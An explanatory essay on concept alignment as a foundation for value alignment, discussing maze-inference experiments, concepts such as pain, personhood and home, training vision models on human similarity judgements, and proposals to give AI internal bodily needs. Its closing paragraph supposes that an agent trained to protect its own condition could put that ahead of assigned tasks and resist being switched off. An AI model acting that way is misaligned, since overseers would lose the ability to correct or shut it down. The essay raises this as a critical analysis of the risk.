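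Machines that try to learn our values from our behaviour also have to understand our concepts. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who would rather get her coffee from a bakery than from a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, but Alice thinks of all buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the route will conclude she prefers the restaurant.

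Rane and colleagues reproduced this mistake in simulated mazes. A program that inferred only the walker's preferences was confidently wrong, while one that also inferred how the walker understood the maze got them right. The possible cost rises steeply with the difference between the observer's and the walker's models of the world. It is at most

γ × R / (1 − γ)² × mismatch,

where R is the largest reward and γ again sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9 and each reward is between 0 and 1, nobody can earn more than 10 in total. Yet if the two models disagree about where just 5 per cent of the probability goes after some action, which is a mismatch of 0.1, the bound already allows a loss of 9.

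The successful program had an advantage because its designers had included Alice's way of seeing the maze among the possibilities it considered. A machine with a different ontology might lack that advantage. If it can't represent how a person sees a situation, it can't infer that she sees it that way.

### Pain, persons and homes

A mug has to suit human hands and mouths, but a machine can learn this as a fact about people. Yudkowsky considers human values much more reflective than the concept of a mug. One commenter on Wentworth's post gives happiness and pain as examples, since they are states of the person who values or dislikes them, and contrasts them with a robot's goal of reducing the amount of blue in the universe. Another replies that any reflective concept can be restated as facts about the person who uses it. We could learn to predict what an alien species values without valuing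 it ourselves.

The reply is right about most cases of pain. Pain affects what people say, how they move and what they avoid, so a system that predicts all of these needs something like a variable for pain, as it does for any natural latent. But these effects are least reliable as evidence in some of the cases that matter most, such as when a patient is awake but paralysed during surgery. Another person can imagine being that patient, but a machine that has never been in pain has to rely on whatever evidence remains. The machine might also have learned a related concept, such as complaints of pain, and would then classify a drug that only silenced the patient as a cure.

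The concept of a person raises a problem that has less to do with bodies. The article on ontology identification discusses what happens when we think of people in terms of brain regions and mental abilities rather than as indivisible. Chimpanzees have some of these but not others, so we could know every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about whether the chimpanzee counts as a person. Similarly, a diamond-making agent that learned about neutrons would have to decide whether carbon-14, a heavier form of carbon, still counted as carbon. Better predictions don't settle such questions, so a robot with an exact copy of a human body would face them too. It could ask its programmers for the answers, as long as its new model of the world still allowed it to identify them.

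A home is partly defined by its affordances, because it has to keep a human body warm, dry and safe enough to sleep. But one of two identical flats may be somebody's home and the other an investment. A machine that classified buildings only by their affordances might treat moving a family from one to the other as harmless, because it would leave out the family's history and attachments. People write about these at length, so a language model may learn more about homes than about how to hold a mug.

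These examples suggest that not everything people care about depends on the body more than mugs do. Pain probably does, but personhood and home depend more on human judgement and history. Drawing the boundary of any of these three concepts in the wrong place matters more than doing so for mugs. A robot that mistakes a soup bowl for a mug does little damage, but one that doesn't count newborn babies as persons could do a great deal.

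### Training vision models on human judgements

One proposed remedy is to make a machine's concepts more like people's. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* that vision models often miss broad relationships that are obvious to people. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Nature published the work in November 2025, and Google DeepMind (2025) presented it as a step towards more intuitive and trustworthy AI.

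The researchers first adjusted one large vision model's internal states to predict people's odd-one-out choices for the THINGS objects. They then used this "teacher" model to pick the odd one out in far more new sets of three photographs than people could have judged. Finally, they trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's choices and its uncertainty about them.

To test the results, they collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. For sets of broadly different things, the untrained models agreed with the majority of people 36 to 57 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 33. The trained models agreed 66 to 69 per cent of the time, while individual people agreed with the rest only 62 per cent of the time. For finer distinctions within a category, the trained models reached 59 to 63 per cent, below the human figure of 66. Training also moved lizards closer to other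 animals in the models' representations.

The training also made the models more useful. When they learned new classes from one labelled photograph per class, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of natural photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The new arrangement of the models' internal states helped with these other tasks, which suggests that the models learned more than how to imitate answers to one kind of question.

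The results are less reassuring about alignment. They concern which pictures look alike, not what a model tracks as one object or what goals a system has. The training also keeps each model close to its original state to preserve its finer distinctions, so concepts that people lack could remain even if the model's overall arrangement of concepts becomes more human. Stronger training might remove them, but some could be useful, like the chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgements contain mistakes and may vary between cultures, so perfect agreement with people may not be desirable. The method also needs human judgements, and few people could pick the odd one out of three sonar echoes as they can with photographs.

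### Giving machines bodily needs

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, propose changing the machine's body instead. They distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the surroundings, from internal embodiment, which is a system's monitoring and regulation of its own internal states, as people do with hunger and temperature. Robotics has concentrated on external embodiment, and they argue that safe AI also requires the internal kind. Kadambi told UCLA Health that the human body acts as "a kind of built-in safety system" because it registers when a person is uncertain, exhausted or in danger.

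Kadambi and colleagues' evidence that current models lack something is mostly about perception. People easily recognise a human figure from about a dozen dots on its joints, but an early Gemini model mistook one for a constellation. Newer models recognised the figure until the researchers rotated it by 20 degrees. The researchers expect more training and better designs to fix many such failures, which makes them weak evidence that a model needs hunger or fatigue. They propose internal embodiment but have not tested it in a language model.

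The evidence cited for the safety claim is that simulated agents helped each other only when their internal states were coupled. But that experiment shows that bodily needs alone do not make an agent kind. The agent with the food had needs in every condition, and without the coupling those needs gave it a reason to keep the food. The helpfulness comes from the goal that the researchers wrote. By the same arithmetic as before, an agent with no needs at all would also hand over the food if its goal depended only on the partner's energy.

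Yoshida and Man do describe one way a similar body might help. In a further experiment, agents could not observe each other's energy directly but could see an outward expression of it, rather like a face. An agent learned how its own expressions depended on its own energy, then used this to interpret its partner's. This required both agents' expressions to depend on energy in exactly the same way. A robot whose battery level controls a row of lights could not interpret a tired human face this way. It would have to learn about faces by observing people, which machines without needs can already do.

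Internal needs could also make a machine less safe. One test that Kadambi and colleagues propose requires an agent to keep variables such as energy and temperature stable by resting or looking for food, even when this conflicts with its assigned task. Training an agent to pass would mean rewarding it for sometimes putting its own condition ahead of what people asked it to do. If being switched off counted as a threat to that condition, the agent would have a reason to resist.
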